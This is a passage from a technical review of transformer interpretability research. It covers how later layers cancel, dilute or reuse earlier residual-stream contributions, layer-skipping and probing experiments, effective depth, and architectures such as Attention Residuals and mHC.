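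Removing a result could be useful because it would free a direction for something else. It could also be harmless in a way that dilution and interference aren't, because the layers that needed the result may have already used it.

### Heads that write against earlier outputs

Elhage and colleagues reported hints of such "memory management". Some MLP neurons had output weights almost opposite in direction to their input weights, so they read a direction and wrote its negative. Some attention heads that attended mainly to the current token did something similar. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that these components might delete information only under certain conditions.

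Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They measured how much of a component's output b was present in a later state a with the ratio

a·b / ‖b‖²

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it is left along that direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer. After the attention sublayer of the third, it was 0.12. Six of that sublayer's eight heads were writing in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 percent of the first head's output in the median case.

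To test whether the six heads would have written the same vectors without the first head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input that the six heads use to compute their values, and left the rest of the stream as it was. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal was a response to what the first head had written, as in the toy case.

This shows that a trained transformer can erase an earlier output, but not how common erasure is. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, and chose that head because it gave the most interesting results. The head's effect on the logits was also unusually constant when they replaced the text, so the later heads may have been removing largely the same vector each time rather than something the model had computed about a particular prompt.

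*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that depends much more on the text. When the model reads "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that the next word will be "love", because it has already occurred. The head detects this prediction, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except this suppression, 76.9 percent of its direct effect on the model's predictions remained over a large sample of web text.

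The head makes the model less likely to output "love", but it doesn't delete the information behind that prediction. The word is still at its own position, and later layers can still attend to it.

### Why neighboring layers oppose each other

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives newer evidence of a much more widespread effect. It measures the cosine between what different layers add to the stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the average between adjacent layers was about −0.2. If two such contributions are equally long, the second undoes a fifth of the first. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average, and neither did adjacent layers in the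 other two families, GPT-2 and Phi.

The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear after 21 percent. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed the contribution, the opposition weakened or reversed.

They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At the "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. They didn't test this directly. Their main evidence is that, among the directions that made up most of one layer's contribution, the next layer reversed some almost completely and strengthened others.

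*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, based on the gated MLPs that most current models use. Each neuron in a gated MLP reads one number from the stream, multiplies it by a second number, its gate, and writes the product along its output direction. The gate usually comes from SiLU, a function that gives small negative values for negative inputs, so a "closed" gate is slightly negative rather than zero. At an input of 1, SiLU gives 0.73, and at −1 it gives −0.27. If a neuron writes along the direction it reads, it strengthens that direction when its gate is open and weakens it a little when the gate is closed.

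In the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, 62 to 83 percent of the gates were closed at any one token. The small negative outputs from closed gates add up to a substantial amount over thousands of neurons. On average, the next MLP cancels 15 to 46 percent of any direction added to the stream.

They also measured how much of this the model makes up for. They removed the previous layer's contribution from the next MLP's input and compared what the MLP wrote with and without it. The table gives averages over part of the first two-thirds of each model, as a fraction of the previous layer's contribution, after correcting for components common to all tokens.

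| Model | Attention adds | MLP would add anyway | MLP cancels in response | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2% | +27.5% | −49.7% | −24.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.7% | +14.8% | −27.6% | −13.5% |
| Mistral-7B | +0.6% | +13.5% | −17.7% | −3.6% |
| GPT-2 | +14.0% | +17.9% | −14.1% | +17.8% |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the next layer leaves about three quarters of the contribution in place. In GPT-2, which has no gates, the next layer reinforces it overall. The gated models don't lose the same share again at every layer. Two layers on, the MLP damps the contribution almost as strongly, but attention adds more in its direction than it did one layer earlier. The average cosine between contributions two layers apart was between −0.06 and +0.06.

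If layers were selectively removing particular contributions, they should damp what the previous layer just wrote more than they damp comparable vectors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this using the previous layer's contribution at a different token. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the other token's contribution slightly more than the actual one. Patrawala and colleagues had taken the reversal of some directions and strengthening of others as a sign of selection, but the same pattern appeared with the other token's contribution.

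Dam and Gopalakrishnan found further support by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gates. The cosine between adjacent layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with unchanged gates. Removing the negative part also made the model worse at predicting text, and it is unclear whether the damping itself is useful or the model had just come to rely on it.

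Dam and Gopalakrishnan's explanation is the better supported of the two. It doesn't rule out selective removal, because they compared whole contributions and didn't look for individual features within them. But it makes a negative cosine weak evidence of erasure. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), which compares each layer's output with the whole stream, does interpret a negative cosine as erasure. If damping shrank every direction by the same proportion, a result would stay as readable relative to the others. Actual damping is uneven, and between a fifth and a third of directions get stronger, so some results will lose more than others.

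### What direct effects on the logits miss

Because the last hidden state is a sum, the logits are sums too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the additive structure justifies splitting up the final output in this way. For a token t with unembedding vector w(t), and ignoring constant terms,

logit(t) = [w(t)·h(0) + w(t)·c(0) + … + w(t)·c(L − 1)] / s

where h(0) is the embedding, c(l) is everything that layer l adds, s is the scale factor from the final normalization, and w(t) includes that normalization's fixed weights. Each term is one layer's direct effect on the logit, and one can split it further by attention head. The method is called direct logit attribution. The arithmetic is exact once s is known, but it is easy to misread what it implies about a component's role.

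In the toy case, suppose that u raises the logit for "9". Direct attribution then credits layer 5 with raising that logit and layer 20 with lowering it by the same amount. All the credit for "27" goes to layer 12. The method misses layer 5's real role, which was to supply layer 12 with the sum, because it leaves out the effects a component has through later components.

Janiak and colleagues found the same kind of error in GELU-4L, which continued the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom". According to direct attribution, the first-layer head favored "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times, its apparent contribution hardly changed, so the head can't have derived that preference from the prompt. The same was true of three other prompts, while the four other heads with the largest apparent contributions changed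 a great deal under the same test. Across random text samples, the third-layer heads cancelled about 61 percent of the first-layer head's apparent effect on the choice between the model's two most likely tokens.

Removing a component and watching the output captures its indirect effects as well, but it can understate what the component normally contributes, because later components may make up for part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues found this in a task where GPT-2 Small has to name the person who receives something. Three heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled them, some later heads began to copy the name themselves. Two others, which normally suppress the copied name, suppressed it less because the prediction was weaker. These two accounted for 39 percent of the compensation.

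Janiak and colleagues recommend combining direct attribution with interventions and using prompts with different correct answers. Varying the correct answer exposes contributions that stay the same regardless, such as that of the head that always favored "bottom".

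## How much do later layers depend on what earlier layers wrote?

In most language models that researchers have tested, later layers depend heavily on what the first half of the layers wrote and much less on what the second half wrote. The second half still affects the next token, because the unembedding reads its contributions too. Models predict text slightly better when each layer can read earlier outputs separately, so adding all the outputs into one stream probably hurts prediction, but the effect seems small.

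### Two ways to remove a contribution

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured with two interventions how much one layer depends on another. As before, c(s) is everything that layer s adds to the residual stream. In the first intervention, they ran a prompt normally and then ran it again without layer s, so that

h̄(s + 1) = h̄(s)

where the bar marks values from the second run. All later layers then work with the changed stream. For each later layer l, the researchers measured how much its own contribution changed:

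‖c(l) − c̄(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

This value is 0 if skipping layer s makes no difference to layer l, and 1 if the difference is as large as layer l's usual contribution.

The second intervention changes the input of one later layer and nothing else. The researchers take the hidden state from the normal run, subtract what layer s wrote,

h̄(l) = h(l) − c(s)

and use the same ratio to compare what layer l writes with and without the subtraction. (The formula in the paper subtracts h(s), the whole state that enters layer s. The text around it describes removing the layer's contribution, and so do Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, who reuse the test.)

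Suppose a model is given "(4 + 5) × 3 =". Layer 5 writes 9, layer 12 reads the 9 and writes 27, and layer 20 reads only the 27. Skipping layer 5 changes what layer 20 writes, because layer 12 no longer has the 9. Subtracting layer 5's contribution from layer 20's input doesn't change what layer 20 writes, because the 27 is still there. Skipping a layer therefore measures its total influence, including what passes through other layers, while the subtraction measures only direct use.

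Both interventions remove everything a layer wrote, so they can't show which part of it mattered. The subtraction also assumes the contribution is still in the stream. If another layer has already cancelled it, subtracting it again leaves its negative, which may change layer l's output. Even if the contribution is still there, a change in layer l's output doesn't prove that layer l uses the earlier layer's result. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that MLPs damp almost any vector in their input, so an MLP's output can change just because there is less to damp.

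A small effect is also ambiguous. Layer s may have written little, or it may have written something substantial that layer l doesn't read. Comparing the effect on several later layers helps distinguish these cases. If subtracting c(s) changes layer s + 1 a lot and layer s + 20 hardly at all, direct use of the contribution has mostly ended by then. If it changes neither, layer s may have written little.

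### The effective layer horizon

TurnTrout, an AI researcher who blogs under that name, asked how far back layers need to read. Since dilution shrinks the share of old contributions, he expected that layers might do without the oldest ones. To test this, one replaces the input of each layer n, from layer k onwards, with the sum of what the last k layers wrote:

c(n − k) + … + c(n − 1)

He calls the smallest k that leaves the model's outputs "qualitatively unchanged" the effective layer horizon.

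Joseph Miller ran a version of this test on the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability, averaged over many tokens. At the shortest horizons the loss was nearly 9, not far below the 10.8 a model would get by treating all tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary as equally likely. It fell smoothly towards the normal 3.14 as the horizon grew, most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, seemed too small to have a horizon.

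The curve exaggerates how much each layer's reach matters, because a longer horizon also restricts fewer layers. With a horizon of 10, the first ten layers can still read everything before them, and with a horizon of 25, the first half of the model can too. TurnTrout points this out and suggests restricting only layer 20 and above while testing horizons up to 20, although this would not test the layers below. GPT-2 XL was also never trained on truncated streams, so some of the damage may come from how unusual they are.

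Even with a short horizon, early results could still reach later layers indirectly. Layer 40 can benefit from a result of layer 3 that it can't read directly if layers in between copy it or use it in their own results. TurnTrout interprets a short horizon as a sign that computations run through many layers in sequence. With a horizon of 1, every computation would have to pass through every layer.

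### What the second half of a model does

Csordás and colleagues applied their interventions mainly to Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. For each pair of layers, they reported the largest change across all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might depend on an early one only occasionally. A low value therefore means the change was small at every token, while a high value could come from a single token.

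Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later layers' contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. Relative to the length of the stream, layers' contributions dropped sharply around the middle of the model, especially those from attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. These smaller contributions may partly explain why late layers influence one another so little. But the late layers' effect on the output shows that they write something important that is still in the stream at the end.

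Csordás and colleagues conclude that the late layers refine the prediction largely independently of one another. They add that, if so, all the information these layers need must be in the residual stream at the same time, which could make the stream's width a bottleneck. It would also mean that results from the first half of the network stay usable through much of the second.

The influence on later tokens was weaker still. The researchers skipped a layer only up to a randomly chosen token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

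In another test, they replaced one token's hidden state at one layer with an average state, which removes nearly everything specific to that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, doing this to any token of an arithmetic problem changed the answer's probabilities up to about the middle of the model, but had little effect in later layers. Most likely, attention had by then copied the needed information to the positions where the model produces the answer. The digits' hidden states may still have contained the digits, but the answer no longer depended much on those states.

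In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, early layers hardly influenced one another across tokens, but from around layer 40 the model started to draw on all of them. In the subtraction test, a single layer directly used the contributions of many earlier ones. If the test is right, those contributions stayed readable for dozens of layers before attention used them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that old results generally become unusable.

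The pattern in the other models also appears outside text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) skipped layers in 26 transformers from seven families that model proteins as sequences of amino acids. Late layers usually had little influence on later computation, and in most families this was clearer in larger models. In the ESM3 family, the least influential layers were mainly the earliest ones. Zhang and colleagues, who studied mainly Qwen3 language models, found the strongest influence in the middle layers.

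### Larger models and harder problems

If models solved long problems by feeding one result into the next, they should use their later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues tested this by averaging layer numbers, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens. They used 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 questions for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. The average didn't rise with difficulty in either dataset. They conclude that models don't solve subproblems and then combine the results.

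That conclusion seems too strong. The Claude study found the intermediate results of one calculation at successively later layers, which looks a lot like the model combining them. A score that averages over whole layers could easily miss a short chain of steps, particularly if easy and hard problems use the same range of layers. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on math problems did use more depth for later steps.

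*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* extends the analysis to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It defines effective depth as the layer at which contributions, on average, stop opposing the stream and start reinforcing it. On GSM8K, that layer came 75 percent of the way through the 1.5B instruct model and 73 percent through the 32B one. Versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't use more of their layers, which suggests they reason better because they write more.

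Other definitions of effective depth give quite different results. One uses the layer at which the model's five most likely tokens begin to overlap with the final five, which puts the 32B model's effective depth at 97 percent of its layers. A third measure, based on the distance between intermediate and final predictions, put the effective depth of a 1.5B reasoning model at layers 20, 1 and 24 on three different tasks. The paper acknowledges that its measures are unstable. They can show roughly where the layers' role changes, but not that the layers after that point are useless. Among 132 open models that Csordás and colleagues compared, deeper ones generally performed better.

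### Small contributions with large effects

Running a model without each of its layers in turn is expensive, so many researchers estimate a layer's importance from how little it changes the hidden state. They use the score

1 − cos(h(l), h(l + 1))

which is 0 if the layer leaves the direction of the state unchanged. A contribution at right angles to the stream and 5 percent as long gets a score of only 0.001. If size were a good guide to importance, one could safely remove such a layer.

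In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that a layer with a low cosine-based relevance score can still be essential. Given any set of distinct prompts with known answers, and any score above zero, they can construct a transformer that answers every prompt correctly but gets every one wrong if its lowest-scoring layer, whose score is no higher than the chosen one, is removed. Later layers amplify the tiny change that this layer makes, while other layers score high by making large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

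Trained models show a milder version of the same problem. Layer 16 of OLMo has a low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by 66 percent on average across ten datasets. Across 28 layers in each of three models, the score correlated moderately with the loss of accuracy in Pythia (absolute correlation 0.46) and weakly in Mistral (0.23) and OLMo (0.15).

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 percent of cases. This test is very strict because it counts a rank off by even one place as wrong, but random rankings of 28 layers would be wrong only slightly more often, in 96.4 percent of cases. The score's error was substantial in 53.6 percent of cases.

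A layer's importance also depends on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41 percent on math problems and by about 1 percent on programming problems. Removing Mistral's layer 23 improved the model's math by about 25 percent and worsened its programming by about 6 percent.

A contribution can therefore make up a tiny share of the stream and still be essential to the answer, so dilution alone doesn't show that later layers have stopped using a result. If removing whole layers lowers accuracy, the cause could be either the loss of a particular result or the unfamiliar state that later layers received, and the test can't distinguish between them.

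### Letting layers read earlier outputs separately

Another way to test whether addition loses useful information is to build models that don't rely on it. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, argues that in standard transformers "information lost through aggregation cannot be selectively recovered in deeper layers". If this loss is a serious problem, models should improve when later layers can read earlier outputs separately.

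In *DenseFormer*, Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) add a step after each layer that takes a weighted average of the current hidden state and all earlier ones. The model learns the weights in training and then uses the same ones for every text. They add only a few thousand parameters to a model with about 100 billion. Pagliardini and colleagues report that this design predicts text as well as much deeper standard models.

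Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones. If X(l) holds all the streams at layer l, the update is

X(l + 1) = B X(l) + C F(A X(l))

where F is what the layer computes. A determines how the layer combines the streams into its input, C how it distributes its output among them, and B how the streams mix on the way to the next layer. A model can keep an old result in one stream while it writes mostly to the others. A layer still can't go back to an individual earlier output, however, because it reads only the current state of the streams.

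Repeated multiplication by an unrestricted B can make training unstable. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a design from DeepSeek, therefore requires B to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and every row and column adds up to 1. Because the columns add up to 1, mixing leaves the total of all streams unchanged, so a result stays in that total by default, as it would in an ordinary residual stream. Because the rows also add up to 1, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and can't grow through mixing. Products of such matrices have the same properties, so this holds over any number of layers. The restriction may have drawbacks, since averaging can make the streams more alike, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint limits what models can express. DeepSeek nevertheless uses mHC in its V4 models, according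 to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Attention Residuals give each sublayer access to every earlier output. If v(0) is the embedding and v(i) the output of sublayer i, the input to sublayer l is

α(0→l) v(0) + α(1→l) v(1) + … + α(l − 1→l) v(l − 1)

In a standard transformer, all these weights are 1. Here they come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1, and each depends on how well a normalized v(i) matches a vector the model learned for sublayer l. That vector is the same for every text, but the weights vary with the outputs. Another version uses fewer resources by adding up the outputs within each block of consecutive sublayers and applying the weights to the block sums.

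The Kimi Team compared these designs in a 16-layer model with 436 million active parameters, using the same settings and amount of compute for each. A lower loss is better.

| What a sublayer can read | Loss |
|---|---|
| One sum of everything (standard transformer) | 1.766 |
| Weighted average with fixed weights (DenseFormer) | 1.767 |
| The last 8 outputs and the embedding, separately | 1.764 |
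| One running sum and the embedding, separately | 1.757 |
| All outputs, with fixed weights | 1.749 |
| Several parallel streams (mHC) | 1.747 |
| Sums of 4 outputs each, separately | 1.746 |
| All outputs, with weights that depend on the text | 1.737 |

The best design lowers the loss by 0.029, which reduces the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 3 percent. Across five model sizes, the block version matched a standard transformer trained with 1.25 times as much computing. This gain is worthwhile for a developer, but it would probably be larger if standard models were losing much of their early work.

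Almost a third of the gain comes from access to the embedding alone. The loss falls by 0.009 when the model can weigh the embedding separately but keeps everything else in one running sum. So at least some of what later layers lack in a standard transformer is probably clear information about the current token, rather than anything an earlier layer computed.

The model that could read only the last eight outputs and the embedding was trained under a restriction similar to the horizon test's. Eight outputs cover four layers, yet the model did no worse than the standard transformer. GPT-2 XL failed with similarly short horizons, but it had not been trained with them. A model trained under this restriction can apparently learn to pass on most of what later layers need.

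The Kimi Team found that DenseFormer did not improve on the standard design, and attributes this to its fixed weights. But their own fixed-weight version achieved more than half of the full gain, so the two must differ in some other way. The finding also conflicts with the improvement that Pagliardini and colleagues reported for DenseFormer, and the comparison covers only one small model.

### Better access or easier training?

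Models with Attention Residuals might perform better because later layers retrieve early results, or just because the models are easier to train. In the Kimi Team's standard model, the earliest layers received much larger gradients (the signals that adjust the weights during training) than the rest, and later layers had to produce larger and larger outputs to have an effect. With the block version of Attention Residuals, gradients were more even and outputs stayed within bounds. Both changes could help even if no layer needed to recover an early result.

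The eight-output model kept the softmax weights but gained almost nothing, which suggests that limiting the size of the numbers isn't enough. But removing direct access to distant outputs also removes the direct routes by which gradients reach early layers, so either change could explain the result.

The models' learned weights suggest that retrieval plays a modest role. Sublayers gave the most weight to the output immediately before them, though the embedding kept some weight throughout and a few layers also drew on much earlier outputs. A more conclusive test would be to block a layer in a trained model from accessing a specific early output and see whether the model then fails at problems that depend on it.

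The gains hold up in larger models. The Kimi Team trained two versions of a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The version with block Attention Residuals scored higher on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. The largest improvement, from 36.9 to 44.4 percent, was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The Kimi Team considers this consistent with better reuse of earlier results, but GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the difference amounts to about 15 of them. On GSM8K, which also requires several steps, the score rose by only 0.7 points.

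Another developer saw a larger improvement there. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that block Attention Residuals raised GSM8K scores by 4.9 points in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and lowered the loss by about 0.017. Moonshot has since adopted the method for Kimi K3. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, puts the overhead at about 4 percent during training and 2 percent during inference.

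Attention Residuals also seem to make depth more useful. The Kimi Team trained 25 model shapes with the same computing budget and number of active parameters. The best standard model had about 60 dimensions of width per layer. The best model with Attention Residuals had about 45, so it was deeper and narrower. This suggests that standard transformers underuse their later layers partly because of how the layers are connected. The connections could limit what layers can read or how well they learn.

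## Which information fades from hidden states as depth increases?

The current token and the ones just before it become harder to read from hidden states in later layers, while the next token becomes easier to read. Grammatical features such as tense and number stay readable in every layer. Some of the reported losses are partly due to how researchers measured them, and none of the studies shows that the information is completely lost.

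### From the current token to the next one

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained small six-layer transformers on the same text for different tasks. Some predicted the next token, as current language models do. Others, called masked models, used the whole sentence to predict tokens that had been hidden or replaced. A third group was trained to translate.

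They wanted to know how much mutual information the hidden state at a token's position has with the token itself. Estimating this requires sorting the states into a manageable number of groups, and binning each of the 512 dimensions separately would produce far too many. Voita and colleagues therefore collected the states for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar states. They then calculated

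I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C)

where T is the token, C is the number of the cluster, and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If every cluster contains only one token, the cluster number determines the token. H(T | C) is then zero and the mutual information is as high as it can be, at most about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens. When clusters start to mix tokens such as "is" and "was", it falls.

In the next-token model, information about the current token fell with each layer while information about the next token rose. The translation model kept much more about the current token, probably because the part of the model that writes the translation still needs information about which word to translate. In the masked model, information about the current token fell in the lower layers and returned in the top two.

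Voita and colleagues caution that such estimates are difficult in high-dimensional spaces, so they checked them another way. They took 1,000 occurrences of a word such as "is" and added 9,000 occurrences of tokens with similar embeddings, such as "are" and "was". For each state of the original word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbors belonged to the same word. Across 100 words, the results closely matched the clustering estimates. In the next-token model, the identity of the preceding token and the current token's position in the sentence also faded. Information about the syntax of the text so far rose and then fell.

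Clusters and nearest neighbors both depend on the largest differences between states. A fall in either measure therefore means that other differences now outweigh the one between "is" and "was", which may still be present. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues covers every position in a next-token model, because each is the last position of a shorter prompt.

### How lost information can return

Information about a token's identity returns to its state in the masked model without breaking the data processing inequality, which limits only the states at all positions together. Voita and colleagues believe the state gets this information back from other positions, which may have picked up the token earlier. The words around the token also narrow down what it can be.

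Alternatively, the token's identity may have been in the state all along, since the embedding stays in the residual stream by default. Information about the context may have outweighed it until the top layers strengthened it again. The clustering method can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Either way, the model's task explains why the token's identity returns. A masked model has to output the token that belongs at each position, while a next-token model usually has to output a different one. Voita and colleagues suggest that training makes a hidden state keep the information needed for its own prediction and by other positions, and lets the rest fade.

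### The ends of names and long words

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that token identity fades much faster at some positions than at others. Tokens often have little to do with meaning. For example, Llama-2-7b receives the word "northeastern" as the four tokens "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to combine these into one meaning, which it usually can't do before the last token because it processes text from left to right.

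Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. Each probe predicted the token at the state's own position, one of the three tokens before it, or the next token. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. On other text from the Pile, the probes for the current and previous tokens gradually became less accurate with depth, while the probe for the next token became more accurate. Voita and colleagues had found the same pattern in much smaller models.

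The researchers then tested the probes on short factual statements, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", keeping only those that the model completed correctly. At the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Mount Passel"), the probes for that token and the tokens before it became much less accurate within the early layers. There was no such drop in the rest of the statement, and at most a milder one at the first and middle tokens of a name. When the subject was a single token, the probes identified the token before it almost every time.

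The last tokens of names and long words in Wikipedia articles showed the same sharp drop, so the short factual statements didn't cause it. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model replaces the tokens with the meaning of the whole expression. For example, once it has read "Star Wars", it represents the film, and the separate words are less useful.

To test this idea, they searched 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences of tokens that became harder to read between layers 1 and 9, while the tokens just before them did not show a similar drop. Of the sequences they found with Llama-2-7b, 44.9 percent were long words or names, but the search found only 1.6 percent of the long words and names in the articles. With Llama-3-8b, only 5 percent of the sequences were long words or names. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists". The drop is clear on average, but it doesn't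 reliably show where a unit of meaning ends. The explanation is still a hypothesis.

### What a failed probe leaves open

The drop that Feucht and colleagues call "erasure" is a fall in the accuracy of linear probes. A linear probe detects each token along one fixed direction, so if the model encodes "Wars" differently at the end of a name, the probe fails even though the information is still there.

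These probes were especially likely to miss such a change because they were trained on ordinary text, in which most positions aren't the end of a name. Feucht and colleagues considered a related problem, that the training data might have contained too few names. They point out that this would also have reduced accuracy at the first and middle tokens of names, and that token sequences from names were about as common in the training data as other sequences. Unfamiliar tokens are therefore unlikely to have caused the drop, but the last token could still be encoded differently. Training new probes only on the last tokens of names would test this better.

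The information may also be present indirectly. A state that represents the film *Star Wars* nearly determines the tokens "Star" and "Wars". A decoder that had learned film names could recover those tokens, but a linear probe could do so only for names whose meaning it had learned to connect with their spelling.

More powerful methods do recover tokens from late layers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* starts from GPT-2's last-layer states, adjusts artificial input embeddings until they produce the same states, and then chooses real tokens. It recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of its errors were common function words. The embeddings of function words lie close to many others, so the errors may come from the search rather than from missing information. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from the internal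 states of large models. But both methods use the states at all positions, so they don't show what a single state retains about the tokens before it.

A useful next step would be to give a small nonlinear network the same states that the linear probes received. If it could identify the tokens, the model would have changed the form of the token information rather than lost it, and a later MLP might also be able to decode it. If it failed, the states would contain little information about the tokens that a decoder of similar strength could use.

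### Are middle layers more informative than the last?

The studies described so far looked at individual tokens. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well each layer represents a whole text, using 32 tasks from a benchmark for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent an entire text. The tasks include recognizing the emotion in a message, grouping research papers by subject, and rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token, and BERT, which predicts masked tokens.

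In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the best layer was often near the middle. The improvement was 2 to 16 percentage points on average. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too specialized in what the model was trained to do. Knowing that the next word is probably "and", for instance, doesn't help with recognizing that a customer is complaining about a lost card.

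The advantage of middle layers looks smaller in a test of newer models. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, averaging the states over all tokens in each text. The tests covered 24 text classification tasks in 31 languages. The table gives average accuracy for the last layer, for the residual stream 60 percent of the way through the model, and for the normalized copy of the stream that the MLP takes as input at that depth.

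| Model | Last layer | Stream at 60% depth | Normalized stream at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6% | 56.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6% | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6% | 55.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9% | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 61.7% | 63.1% |
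| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5% | 62.6% | 64.2% |

Moving from the last layer to 60 percent depth changed the accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. With the normalized copy, the gain was 2.0 to 3.5 points. That copy comes from just before the layer's MLP adds its output, but otherwise it differs from the residual stream only in scale. Normalization can't add information, so most of the extra gain probably comes from making the same information easier for the classifier to use. One reason may be that normalization gives all tokens roughly equal weight in the average, which a few tokens with very long state vectors can otherwise dominate.

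The last-layer results in the table also come from unnormalized states, which puts the last layer at a disadvantage compared with the normalized copy. But when Odonnat and colleagues compared normalized states with one another, an intermediate layer still beat the last one in all nine models. The best layer was around 70 percent of the way through the network in Qwen3 and near 50 percent in the other two families. The middle layers therefore have a real but modest advantage on this type of task.

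Skean and colleagues may have found larger differences partly because of the tasks they used. Only 10 of the 32 were classification tasks of this sort. Most of the others compare embeddings directly, by distance or angle, so a few very large entries can distort the result. A trained classifier can learn to ignore such entries, so a layer can do badly on the comparison tasks even if all the relevant information is easy to decode.

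### Does low entropy mean lost information?

Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the states of a prompt's tokens spread out at each layer. They compute the dot product of every pair of states, arrange the results in a matrix and find its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which show how strongly the states extend along different directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives a set of shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the entropy is

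S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Skean and colleagues measured how evenly hidden states spread across different directions. In Pythia, the spread became much less even in the middle layers, and more so in larger versions of the model. They interpret this as compression, in which the model filters out unneeded detail.

But the entropy rises again towards the end of the model, and the information in all the states together can't increase with depth. The entropy must therefore be measuring something other than the amount of information. It is also low in about the same layers that did best on the embedding tasks.

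A few very large values could explain the fall. Suppose the states extend equally in 100 directions, each with an eigenvalue of 1. The entropy is log 100, or about 4.6. If the model adds one direction with an eigenvalue of 9,900, the entropy drops to 0.10, which corresponds to only 1.1 equally used directions. The original 100 directions haven't changed, and a linear probe could still read them.

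In a study of 25 models, Li and Subramani (2025, *Model Internal Sleuthing*) counted how many directions account for most of the variation between hidden states. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number collapsed in the middle layers and recovered at the end. It collapsed where the states had unusually large entries, which reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3-8B, whose largest entries were around 30 to 40, the number declined gradually. Probes remained accurate in the layers where the number collapsed.

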